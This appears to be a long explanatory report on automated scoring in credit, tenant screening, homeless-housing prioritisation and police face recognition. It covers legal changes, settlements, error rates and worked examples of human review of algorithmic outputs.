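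Her next step should depend on the model. If she pays down her cards, her risk falls to 7% under model A and the software approves her. Under model B it falls to 12%, and an underwriter still has to decide. The reasons describe each model accurately, but she can't tell from them whether a change she can make would be enough.

The law doesn't require lenders to explain how a factor counted against an applicant. Under the regulation's commentary, a notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. A lender must also disclose a factor such as "age of automobile" even if its relevance to credit isn't clear to the applicant. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees these rules, advised that a model's complexity doesn't excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. In 2023 it added that vague labels such as "purchasing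 history" would probably be insufficient. The basic duty to give specific reasons comes from the regulation and doesn't depend on that advice.

A more helpful notice would tell her that she would have passed if she had used less than, for example, 40% of her card limits. Lenders can reasonably worry that applicants will treat this as a promise, when the threshold may change before they reapply. To address this, lenders could date the statement and say how long it holds. Even a bare reason has some value, because someone who has never missed a payment and reads "late payments" knows that her file may contain a mistake.

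### Discrimination without intent

The reasons given for one refusal can't show that a model refuses one group far more often than another. Until 2026, Regulation B addressed this through disparate impact, also called the effects test, under which a neutral practice could be unlawful because of its results. Suppose two models predict default equally well. The first approves 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, and the second approves 59% and 52%. A lender that chose the first could have faced liability without intending to discriminate, because the second would have met its business needs with a much smaller disparity.

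The CFPB has removed that test. Financial Services Perspectives (2026) reports that the bureau proposed the change in November 2025 and issued the final rule on 22 April 2026. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts for-profit lenders' special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Its effective date was 21 July. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the bureau adopted the rule as proposed despite roughly 64,500 comments, most of which opposed it.

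The bureau argues mainly from the wording of ECOA, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. According to KPMG (2026), it concludes that this phrase doesn't refer to an action's effects. The law firm Winthrop & Weinstine (2026) reports that the bureau also points out that the Supreme Court has not accepted disparate-impact claims under every anti-discrimination law. The firm expects the rule to reduce banks' compliance and litigation risk. Supporters of such a change can add that fear of liability may lead lenders to stop using information that predicts repayment.

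Opponents can point to the old regulation, which cited ECOA's legislative history as evidence that Congress wanted an effects test. The consumer law centre NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) argues that the rule guts the bureau's fair lending enforcement. The objection seems especially strong for automated decisions. A model has no intentions, and its developers may never have looked at race, so a rule against deliberate discrimination will miss most of the disparities models produce. Deliberately using a neutral fact as a stand-in for race is still unlawful, but it is hard to prove.

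Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework* (2026) notes that courts may not agree with the bureau. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. In 2015, the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. Applicants generally have five years to sue under ECOA, long enough for a court or a new administration to restore the disparate-impact test. A cautious lender would therefore keep comparing approval rates and looking for less discriminatory models. Other lenders now have less reason to look for such models, at least for car loans and credit cards.

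## Housing: tenant screening and the accuracy of records

Landlords, like lenders, never find out how the people they refused would have behaved. Large banks test their models before using them, while most landlords buy a finished report and may see little of what went into it. Renters depend heavily on the records in that report being accurate and belonging to them.

Suppose the warehouse worker applies for a flat. The landlord sends her name, birth date and recent addresses to a screening company, which searches credit files, eviction cases and criminal records. The company's software matches records to her, then applies a scoring model or the landlord's own criteria. The report the landlord receives may contain the records themselves, a score, or only a recommendation such as "decline".

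### Two thousand records under one name

Court files rarely include a Social Security number, so screening companies match people mainly by name and birth date. Suppose the warehouse worker is called Maria Garcia and has never been to court. The company has 2,000 court records of other women with that name, with birth dates spread evenly over 50 years.

| What has to match | Other women's records expected in her report |
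|---|---|
| Name only | 2,000 |
| Name and year of birth | 40 |
| Name, month and year | 3.3 |
| Name and full birth date | 0.11 |

Even if a screening company requires an exact match on name and full birth date, a tenant with a common name can have about a 10% chance of being matched to at least one stranger's record, while a tenant with a rare name has almost no chance. The risk is therefore higher in ethnic groups where many people share a few surnames. Eviction files often omit the birth date, so the company has only a name and the address the tenant had to leave.

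Stricter matching reduces these errors but misses more genuine records. In this invented example, 500 of 10,000 applicants really do have a court record:

| Matching rule | Genuine records found | Genuine records missed | Applicants given a stranger's record | Share of matches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same surname, similar first name or birth date | 490 | 10 | 600 | 55% |
| Same full name and birth date | 450 | 50 | 40 | 8% |
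| Same full name, birth date and a past address | 350 | 150 | 3 | Under 1% |

Moving from the second rule to the third spares 37 people a false record and misses 100 more genuine ones. The change is worth making if a false record is more than 2.7 times as harmful as a missed one, which seems likely when the false record makes someone lose a home and the missed one may be a five-year-old eviction. The company has a commercial reason to choose differently, because its customers are landlords, who complain when it fails to flag a bad tenant but never find out that an applicant was wrongly flagged.

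The company could avoid much of this trade-off by letting the software search loosely and having an employee confirm each match before the report goes out. The loosest rule produces 1,090 possible matches. At ten minutes each, checking them adds an average of about 65 seconds of work per application. This is a good use of a human reviewer, who can look for a middle name or phone the applicant.

### "Maximum possible accuracy"

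The US Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 requires screening companies to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". The duty concerns procedures, so a company that reports a false record despite careful checks has not necessarily broken the law. The Act also sets no maximum error rate.

Regulators and courts have partly clarified what the accuracy duty requires. In 2018 the screening company RealPage paid $3 million to settle a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had matched applicants to criminal records when the surname was identical but the first name, middle name or birth date matched only roughly. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, a jury found that the credit bureau TransUnion had breached the accuracy duty by comparing only first and last names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that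 1,853 class members could recover damages because TransUnion had sent false alerts about them to businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because their alerts had stayed in TransUnion's files.

The CFPB advised in 2021 that matching records by name alone is not a reasonable procedure under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. It withdrew that advice in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The Act has not changed, so a company that returned to name-only matching would still be taking a large legal risk.

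TransUnion's rental screening business had a different problem, which better matching would not have solved. In October 2023 TransUnion and its subsidiary agreed to pay $15 million to settle a complaint by the two agencies. The FTC called this its largest recovery in a tenant screening case. According to the complaint, the subsidiary:

- listed several stages of one eviction case as if they were separate evictions
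- left out dismissals, or reported a judgment for the landlord in a case the court had dismissed
- labelled the sum a landlord had claimed as the "Judgment Amount"
- included records that courts had sealed
- often failed to tell renters which vendors had supplied their records.

If a former landlord sued Maria Garcia for $2,000, amended the claim, and dropped it when she proved she had paid, her tenant screening report could still show two evictions and a $2,000 judgment. These entries would come from her own court file, even though she had never lost a case or owed the money.

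The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2023) required the screening companies to pay $15 million, of which $4 million was a penalty and $11 million went to two groups of renters. The first group had disputed eviction records and got them changed, and the second had been recommended for denial based on an eviction case with no recorded outcome. The companies must now leave out sealed and unresolved cases, list each case only once, and report no dollar amounts except final judgments and payments toward them. They must also look for the root causes of disputes and have a compliance committee that meets every quarter and reports to the parent company's board.

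The companies neither admitted nor denied the claims. In a statement published in WTOP's *TransUnion accused of illegal practice with rental background checks* (2023), TransUnion said it expected its changes to eviction reporting to become the industry standard. These rules are easier to check than a general duty of accuracy, because anyone who finds an unresolved case in a report can tell that it breaks them. Randomly checking reports against court files is a better way to monitor them than relying on disputes, because renters who never see their reports don't dispute them.

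### A correction that comes too late

A landlord who refuses an applicant because of a screening report must tell the applicant so, name the screening company, and explain that the applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute it. The company generally has 30 days to investigate a dispute, or up to 45 if the applicant sends more information during that time. It must correct or delete anything it finds to be wrong or can't verify.

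But the landlord does not have to keep the flat empty during the dispute. If he refuses her on Monday and lets it to someone else on Wednesday, a company that settles the dispute in half the permitted time is still about two weeks late. The CFPB's *TransUnion Rental Screening Solutions, Inc. and Trans Union LLC* lists the harms such errors cause renters, including longer searches, more application fees, temporary housing and higher rents. The correction may not help with her next application either, because TransUnion's subsidiary bought its eviction records from LexisNexis, and another company using the same source could repeat the mistake.

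US law protects job applicants better than renters. An employer must give an applicant a copy of the background report before acting on it, while a landlord only has to send a notice afterwards. Giving renters three days to respond would cost a landlord about $150 on a flat that rents for $1,500 a month, and only when a report contained something damaging. But Beverly and Howard report in *HUD Announces Key Fair Housing Updates* that the National Apartment Association, the landlords' trade body, has asked the US housing department to streamline screening by shortening the time applicants get to dispute errors.

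Under the Colorado order, TransUnion's subsidiary must give anyone who asks a free copy of everything it might send a landlord. This helps renters who check their records before applying, though they still have to guess which of many companies the next landlord will use. The subsidiary must also offer landlords a template for refusal letters that prompts them to attach the report and state their main reasons, but landlords can ignore the prompts.

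In Europe, the accuracy principle in Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Whoever controls the data must take every reasonable step to erase or correct errors without delay. This can cover the landlord as well as the screening company, and both must be able to show that they comply. A renter who asks for a correction can normally expect a response within a month, which is no faster than in the US. Renters also have a more useful right to make an organisation restrict its use of disputed data while it checks them, although none of these rules oblige a landlord to hold a flat. An organisation that corrects a record must also tell those it sent the record to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

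### True records and a poor prediction

In the other major US case, the records behind the score could all have been accurate. In 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat with a housing voucher, which meant that a public agency would pay much of her rent directly to the landlord. The property manager refused her because of her score from the screening company SafeRent. She sent references showing that she had paid her rent on time for 16 years, but the manager replied that it could not override the result.

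Louis and other applicants sued SafeRent, arguing that its score gave weight to credit history and debts unrelated to rent, ignored housing vouchers, and so put Black and Hispanic applicants at an unjustified disadvantage. A voucher greatly reduces the landlord's risk. If the rent is $1,500 and the agency pays $1,100, the tenant owes $400, and the landlord still gets 73% of the rent in a month when she pays nothing. A model trained on tenants who owed the full rent may badly overestimate that risk.

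SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing, and the court gave final approval in November 2024. No court decided whether the old score was discriminatory. For five years, the company may not score applicants who use housing vouchers unless an independent organisation has validated the score. Validation is a sensible remedy, provided it compares predicted and actual missed rent among voucher holders.

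### What can a landlord add?

In a Connecticut case, a mother wanted her severely disabled son, Mikhail Arroyo, to move in with her. Leasing staff learned only that screening software had found a disqualifying record for him, which was a shoplifting charge that prosecutors had dropped. A trial judge ruled in 2023 that the screening company, a subsidiary of CoreLogic, had not breached the Fair Housing Act, because the housing provider had chosen the criteria and made the decision. A Massachusetts judge let the claim against SafeRent go ahead that summer. A renter can therefore be told by a manager that he can't override the software, while the company that supplies it says it only advises managers.

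Landlords who see only "decline" can't tell a correct recommendation from a wrong one, so any overrides are guesses. Landlords who see the records could notice that a court dismissed the case or that the birth date is wrong, but it is less certain that they would. In an experiment, Wonyoung So found that landlords assessing screening reports tended to hold a court record against an applicant whatever the outcome of the case, and to rely on a score when the report had one.

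Giving landlords more discretion also carries risks. Eva Rosen, Philip Garboden and Jennifer Cossyleon interviewed landlords in several US cities and found that large ones relied on screening software, while small ones often relied on gut feeling and visits to applicants' current homes. A landlord who judges a family by its home could easily discriminate more than the software does. It would probably be better for landlords to write down in advance which records matter and how old they can be, then receive only confirmed records with their outcomes, and no overall score. They could then make an exception to these rules for a stated fact, such as Louis's 16 years of paying rent.

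A landlord's inattention can protect the screening company. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that a renter could not lead a class action over a report that wrongly suggested he might be on a sanctions list, because there was no evidence that anyone at the property company had read and understood that entry.

### The housing department steps back

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which enforces the Fair Housing Act, told staff in a memo of 16 September 2025 to focus all their resources on cases with the strongest evidence of intentional discrimination, Beverly and Howard report. In January, HUD (2026) proposed to remove its own rules on disparate impact, the test that the CFPB has dropped for credit, and leave the matter to the courts. A HUD (2026) notice scheduled for publication on 10 August extended the plan to organisations that the department funds. The January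 rule was still a proposal at that point.

HUD argues that courts no longer defer to its interpretation, that its rules have fallen behind the case law, and that removing them affects nobody's rights. Landlords add that ordinary practices such as criminal background checks could expose them to claims even when they meant no harm. HUD is formally correct about rights, since the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling still allows such claims over housing and renters can sue within two years. The suit against SafeRent was private and could go ahead today. But Lehman (2026), in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, points out that judges would have to decide such claims without the department's test for who must prove what. Few people who have just lost a flat can pay for statisticians to examine a scoring model.

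The status of HUD's guidance on tenant screening is uncertain. In April 2024, HUD told landlords and screening companies to choose relevant criteria, ensure that records are accurate, let applicants challenge them and test models for discrimination, according to Rodriguez, in *Housing Regulators*. HUD's *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents* (2026) lists eight withdrawn documents, including a companion guide on digital advertising. Williams (2026), in *HUD Publishes Federal Register Notice Announcing Withdrawal of Additional Agency Guidance Documents*, lists 13 more, including advice on criminal records. The screening guidance is on neither list, but this is weak evidence that it still applies, because the September 2025 memo also rescinded any guidance that conflicts with the new priorities.

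Rodriguez also describes a 2020 HUD rule that would have let a defendant answer a disparate-impact claim by showing that its "predictive analysis accurately assessed risk". The rule never took effect. Its weakness is that an analysis can be accurate overall and still perform poorly for a group, such as voucher holders.

States may fill part of the gap. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026) reports that 14 attorneys general said in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in housing. Housing discrimination is also getting harder to measure. The alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026) counts 20,805 complaints handled by local groups and the Justice Department in 2025, down from 24,001. This drop is poor evidence that discrimination has declined. The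 alliance, which campaigns against housing discrimination, says that cuts forced some groups to close temporarily and that HUD refused to share its own figures for the first time since the reports began in 1996.

### Ranking people who have no home

Scores also help decide who gets publicly funded housing. From 2013 many American communities used a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool) to rank homeless people for permanent supportive housing, which combines a subsidised home with services. Staff asked about matters such as health, drug use and time spent homeless, and added up the points. A single adult could score up to 17, and a score of 8 or more pointed towards supportive housing.

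Here a low score does the harm. Rodriguez cites a 2019 report which found that communities of colour received lower priority scores than white people, who were more likely to get priority for supportive housing. One probable reason is that the score depended on what people would tell a stranger. Suppose two men both have a mental illness, a drug problem and a history of being attacked. The first mentions all three and scores 9. The second, who has learned to distrust officials, mentions none and scores 6. His record is false because he left things out, and matching would not reveal the error. The questions could also favour some kinds of hardship over others, for example by asking about diagnoses that people with less access to doctors never receive.

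OrgCode, the consultancy that helped create the VI-SPDAT, announced in late 2020 that it would phase out the tool. No single system replaced it. Some communities rewrote the questions. Allegheny County, whose child-welfare hotline used a faulty risk score, built a model that works mainly from records the county already holds. The model predicts whether someone will have a mental health hospital stay, a jail booking or frequent emergency room visits in the next year if they remain homeless.

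This means people don't have to confide in an interviewer, but it measures contact with public services rather than need. A man who avoids hospitals because of the bills will look healthier than he is, and someone in a heavily policed area may look more at risk of jail. A caseworker who knows why the man avoids hospitals can correct the first error if the county lets her move him up the list.

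## Policing: face recognition, risk scores and the officer's check

Police who use face recognition to search for a suspect can mistakenly arrest someone who only looks like the suspect, much as a tenant screening company can mistake a renter for a stranger who shares her name.

Police use face recognition in two main ways. In a one-off search, usually after a crime, they compare an image of an unknown person with a database of known people. In live scanning, cameras compare everyone who walks past with a watchlist of people the police want to find. Officers have days or weeks to check the result of a one-off search. They have only seconds to react to a live alert, but they can ask the person to identify themselves.

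### From a shop camera to an arrest

Suppose a shop camera films a woman stealing a handbag. She looks rather like the warehouse worker, whose photo is in the police database. A search would normally go like this:

1. An officer chooses a still from the footage, called the *probe image*.
2. Software converts the face into a list of numbers, compares it with the numbers for every photo in the database, and ranks the photos by similarity.
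3. The software drops every candidate whose similarity score is below a threshold. With no threshold it always returns somebody, even if the thief isn't in the database.
4. An examiner compares the remaining candidates with the probe image, and either picks one or rejects them all.
5. The examiner gives that person's name to an investigator as an *investigative lead*, which is a reason to look into her but not evidence that she did it.
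6. The investigator looks for corroboration that doesn't depend on her face, such as phone location data or the handbag itself.
7. If there is enough evidence, police arrest her.

British forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photos. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the database's software, a trained operator and then an investigating officer must look at any match, and must always seek corroboration. How much these checks protect people depends on how many innocent people the software returns as possible matches, and on how well the operator can tell them from the culprit.

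### Test scores and real searches

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the main tester of face recognition software. The French developer IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reports that it ranked first in most scenarios in NIST's latest results, from August 2026, including searches of 12 million identities. It also reports a top-tier result for keeping false positives even across groups. The best algorithms have had very low error rates for years. IDEMIA scored 99.88% on a database of that size in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*.

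Detroit's police chief, James Craig, gave a very different figure in 2020, saying the software, used alone, would misidentify people about 96% of the time. Both figures could be roughly right, because they describe different searches.

One difference is the photos. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributes the low error rates in its tests to mostly excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. A ceiling camera might catch the thief from above, in bad light and with half her face under a cap. With less facial detail to compare, the software gives her own photo a lower similarity score, and some strangers may score higher. Officers have sometimes searched with much worse images. Clare Garvie of Georgetown University reported in 2019 that New York detectives with a blurred image of a beer thief searched instead with a photo of the actor Woody Harrelson,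 because they thought the thief looked like him.

The other difference is that a test of correct matches uses only people who are in the database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software behind the British database in this way, using good photos of volunteers. The software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But if the police search for a thief they have never photographed, every candidate the software returns is innocent of the theft.

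The laboratory therefore also ran searches for people who were not in the database. With the threshold at 0.8, the software still returned a candidate in some of them:

| Person in the probe image | False candidates per 1,000 searches |
|---|---|
| White | 0.4 |
| Asian | 40 |
| Black | 55 |
| Black men only | 4 |
| Black women only | 99 |

At a threshold of 0.9, the software returned no false candidates, but it found the right person in only 91.9% of all searches and 87% of searches for Black people.

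These figures probably understate the false positive rates in real searches. The test database held about 180,000 photos, while the real one holds about 19 million, and every extra photo is another chance of a lookalike. If those chances were independent, the rate in the larger database would rise from 0.04% to about 4% for white people and from 5.5% to nearly 100% for Black people. This calculation is crude, and the real database has a different mix of people, but an error rate from a small database can't be applied to a large one.

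NIST found similar gaps in 2019, with false positive rates often differing between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. These rates were highest for African and East Asian people and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Some of the most accurate programs showed little difference in database searches, so a police force can avoid much of the problem by buying better software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that Britain was using a 2020 version of Cognitec's software, which the developer had since updated several times.

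British police also had a quicker remedy but gave it up. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the threshold for a possible match, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a drop from 14,000 searches with a possible match to 3,500. Forces complained about losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the change a month later.

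The published numbers don't show how many of the lost candidates were real suspects. Many may have been innocent strangers, in which case the forces lost very little. But poor footage also lowers the scores of correct matches, so the stricter threshold may have excluded many real suspects. A low threshold is defensible if examiners reliably reject the strangers, and the Home Office relies on them to do so when it says that manual checks protect people from the software's bias.

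### Why a false match is hard to reject

A face recognition search picks out the people an examiner is most likely to mistake for the thief. Suppose one person in 10,000 looks enough like the thief to fool a careful examiner. A database of 10 million people then contains about 1,000 of these lookalikes, and good software puts them near the top of the list. An examiner who almost never confuses two people chosen at random may still mistake one of them for the thief.

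Lookalikes can greatly increase the number of wrong leads. Suppose police run 1,000 searches, and the top candidate is the culprit in half of them and an innocent person in the other half. An examiner who accepts 90% of the true matches produces 450 correct leads. If he accepted 2% of the innocent candidates, as he might with random strangers, he would add 10 wrong leads. If he accepts 20% because they are lookalikes, he adds 100, and 18% of his leads point to the wrong person.

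In 2015, David White and colleagues tested people on this task with lists of eight candidates from software used to check passport applications. Untrained people made errors on more than half of the lists for adults. Passport staff who used such software in their daily work did no better, but specialist examiners did about 20 percentage points better. Practice alone apparently doesn't teach people to reject lookalikes, perhaps because staff seldom find out when they are wrong.

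Specialists can be very good at comparing faces. In a 2018 study led by NIST's Jonathon Phillips, participants compared 20 difficult pairs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the median score was 0.93 for forensic examiners and 0.68 for students, while the best software scored 0.96. Combining one examiner's ratings with that software's usually gave a perfect score. However, the examiners had up to three months and did not see the software's ratings. A police examiner usually has far less time and sees only faces that the software has already picked.

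The most useful field evidence comes from early trials of live face recognition in London, which Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray observed for a 2019 report. The system produced 42 usable alerts. Officers dismissed 16 as not credible and tried to stop the other 26 people, but lost four in the crowd. Of the 22 they stopped, 14 were the wrong person. Even if all 16 dismissals were right, the officers caught only 16 of the 30 known false alerts. Today's software produces far fewer false alerts, but officers are presumably no better at spotting them.

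A witness may not catch a false match either. Police often show a witness a line-up of photos and treat a positive identification as separate evidence. Suppose a witness picks the real thief 60% of the time. If police suspected an innocent woman for an unrelated reason, the witness might pick her 10% of the time, so being picked is six times as likely if she is guilty. If police suspected her because software found that she looks like the thief, the witness might pick her 40% of the time. The ratio then falls to 1.5, because the witness is mostly confirming the resemblance that put her in the line-up.

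### Robert Williams and the Detroit settlement

In 2018 someone stole watches from a Detroit shop. State police ran a face recognition search using a still from the security video, and the ninth candidate was an expired driving-licence photo of Robert Williams, a Black man from a Detroit suburb. Detroit police put the photo in a set of six and showed them to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft itself. She picked Williams. Police arrested him in front of his family in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours.

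Neither the examiner nor the contractor added any information that wasn't in the footage. A phone call to ask where Williams had been that day would have been a better check than another look at the photos.

In February 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a face recognition search and a line-up in which the victim identified her. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, but the woman in the video was not visibly pregnant.

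Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024. It paid him $300,000 and accepted rules that a court can enforce for four years:

- Police may not arrest anyone based only on a face recognition result, or on a line-up that directly follows one.
- They may not put someone in a line-up because of a face recognition lead unless independent and reliable evidence links that person to the crime.
- Officers must have training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
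- The department must review every case since 2017 in which it used face recognition to get an arrest warrant.

The rule on line-ups is probably the most valuable, because it stops police from treating one resemblance as two pieces of evidence. A supervisor can also check whether officers followed it, which isn't possible with a duty to "review matches carefully".

The settlement binds only Detroit. In January 2025, *The Washington Post* reported that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after a face recognition match without independent evidence against them. In June 2026, when a Florida man sued over his arrest, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reported that the technology had been linked to more than a dozen wrongful arrests.

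One of the worst cases involves Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old from Tennessee. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake launches $10 million* reports that US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting four children. She spent six months in jail and is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective. In her complaint, she alleges that police treated the facial recognition match as sufficient grounds for arrest without corroboration, according to *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months* (McConvey, 2026).

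Police may act on a face recognition match from a search they did not run. In Reno, Nevada, an officer arrested a man whom a casino's system had matched to a banned customer. According to *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026), the city's liability depends on how it trained its officers.

Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024 after a face recognition match, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he wasn't at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge ruled in November 2026 that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also refused, at this stage, to give the detective immunity from the lawsuit. According to the complaint, officers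 were already supposed to treat a match only as a lead under department policy. If so, the policy didn't prevent Osorio's arrest, and the threat of personal liability may protect future suspects better.

The dozen or so known cases are few compared with all the face recognition searches American police have run, but they are a minimum, because these people could prove where they were or what they looked like. Someone who was home alone at the time would find it much harder to prove their innocence, and may never learn that the case began with a search.

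### Scanning a crowd

Live scanning looks much more accurate. *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, from London's Metropolitan Police, reports that the force's cameras scanned more than three million faces in a year and produced 12 false alerts, or fewer than one per 250,000 faces. None of the false alerts led to an arrest.

From October 2025 to March 2026 the Met ran fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London. More than 470,000 people passed them, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), and police made 173 arrests. Suppose 200 of those who passed were on the watchlist. In tests of the Met's system by the National Physical Laboratory (2023), it detected 89% of such people at a threshold of 0.6, which would give 178 true alerts. The number of false ones is 470,000 multiplied by the false-alert rate, which depends heavily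 on the settings:

| False-alert rate | False alerts expected in Croydon | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Test, watchlist of 10,000: 1 in 6,000 | 78 | 70% |
| Test, watchlist of 1,000: 1 in 60,000 | 8 | 96% |
| Met's figure for a year: 1 in 250,000 | 2 | 99% |

A watchlist ten times as long produces about ten times as many false alerts, because each passer-by has ten times as many chances of resembling someone on it. The Met typically uses a stricter threshold of 0.64, which probably explains much of its better result. At that threshold, the system would also miss some of the 178.

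Low error rates don't make alerts reliable where few wanted people walk past. The British Transport Police, who cover the railways, also tried live scanning at London stations. By June 2026 they had scanned over 330,000 faces, and the only alert was false, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The error rate was lower than the Met's, but the trial had produced no correct alerts. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that by September the trial had covered more than 500,000 faces and cost £320,000 without leading directly to an arrest.

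The police case for face recognition rests mainly on the Met's results. The force credits live scanning with more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024, and says over 1,400 people have been charged or cautioned. More than 100 of those arrested were sex offenders. Some of the people arrested would surely have stayed free for longer without the cameras, since officers can't memorise thousands of faces. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) adds that crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5% from the year before. That figure is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show how much crime fell in similar places without cameras.

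Eight of the Met's ten false face recognition alerts in the year to September 2025 involved Black people. The Met called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The sample is small, but if 30% of the people scanned were Black and everyone ran the same risk, eight or more of ten false alerts would involve Black people only about once in 600 such samples. At 40%, it would happen about once in 80. One possible explanation is that many people on the watchlists are Black, which would give Black passers-by more chances of a false match even if the software treated everyone alike. The Met could test this by publishing the ethnic makeup of the watchlists and of the people scanned.

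A false alert usually does less harm than a false lead, because the person is there and can show identification. Even so, Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime campaigner whom the cameras wrongly identified, says officers held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. A correct match can also lead to a wrongful stop if the watchlist still includes someone the police no longer want.

### Two pairs of eyes

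Under Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, a deployer of a system that identifies people at a distance may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. They may work for the same organisation, and one of them may be the system's operator.

A second examiner adds less than a fully independent check would, because a lookalike who fools one person tends to fool the next. In the earlier example, one examiner produced 450 correct leads and 100 wrong ones. If a second examiner had the same error rates and made mistakes independently, the pair would confirm 405 correct leads and only 20 wrong ones. If the correlation between their errors were 0.5, they would confirm about 428 correct leads and 60 wrong ones. A different kind of check would remove far more of the wrong leads. If phone data placed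 only one innocent candidate in 100 near the crime by chance, the 100 wrong leads would fall to one, though police would also lose some culprits who had left their phones at home.

Police may be exempt from the rule, which doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A government could argue that two checks are too slow for live alerts, which is reasonable when a suspect is walking away. That argument doesn't seem to excuse skipping them for a search that is followed by an arrest weeks later.

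Like the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, Article 14(5) applies from December 2027. The Act has separately banned police from using live face scanning in public places since February 2025, except for a few purposes such as finding kidnap victims, preventing a terrorist attack or locating suspects in serious crimes. For searches after the event, the Act will also forbid police from relying solely on the system's output to make a decision that harms someone.

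### British rules in late 2026

Britain has no law specifically on police face recognition. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* calls the existing legal basis a patchwork of common law, data protection and human rights legislation. In 2026 a court rejected a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's use of live face recognition and found that the force's policy complied with human rights law. The ruling doesn't oblige other forces to adopt the same policy.

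On 4 November the government announced plans for a law on police use of face recognition. Police could use the technology only when it is proportionate and intelligence suggests that wanted people may be in the area. Forces would need independent tests for bias by age, sex and race. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules. The government also said that new software for one-off searches would be available to forces from 2027. It had earlier expected to try out this software in early 2026.

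The plans leave the human check vague. In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), published on 17 November, Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner William Webster welcomed them but asked what "meaningful oversight" would look like in practice and whether the watchdog would have enough resources. He had also seen forces run live scanning in different ways. The government had not yet introduced the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the rules. On 25 November, Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology, announced in *New inquiry* (2026).

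The bill could usefully copy Detroit's rule on independent evidence. British forces already tell officers to seek corroboration, and by November 2025 they had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. But by June 2026, campaigners were citing the case of a man police had wrongly arrested after a match.

### Predicting crimes and offenders

Other police software predicts who will commit a crime or where one will happen, so an officer has no face or document to compare with the result.

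Durham Constabulary, in north-east England, used the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to help custody officers decide what to do with arrested people. The tool combined 509 decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions, and learned from about 104,000 custody records. It used 34 facts, mostly about age and criminal history, to predict whether someone would commit a serious offence, a lesser one or none in the next two years. People at moderate risk could join a programme that let them avoid prosecution.

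On later cases, HART put about 63% of people in the right group. Its developers designed it to be more likely to overestimate risk than to underestimate it, which suits a police force worried about violence but could keep someone off the programme. The officer made the final decision and, unlike the tool, could talk to the person. Bail judges have the same advantage over pretrial risk scores, but most use it badly. Durham stopped using HART in 2020 because keeping it up to date took too many resources. The AI Act now bans tools that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will offend, but allows tools that support a human assessment already based on facts linked to a crime.

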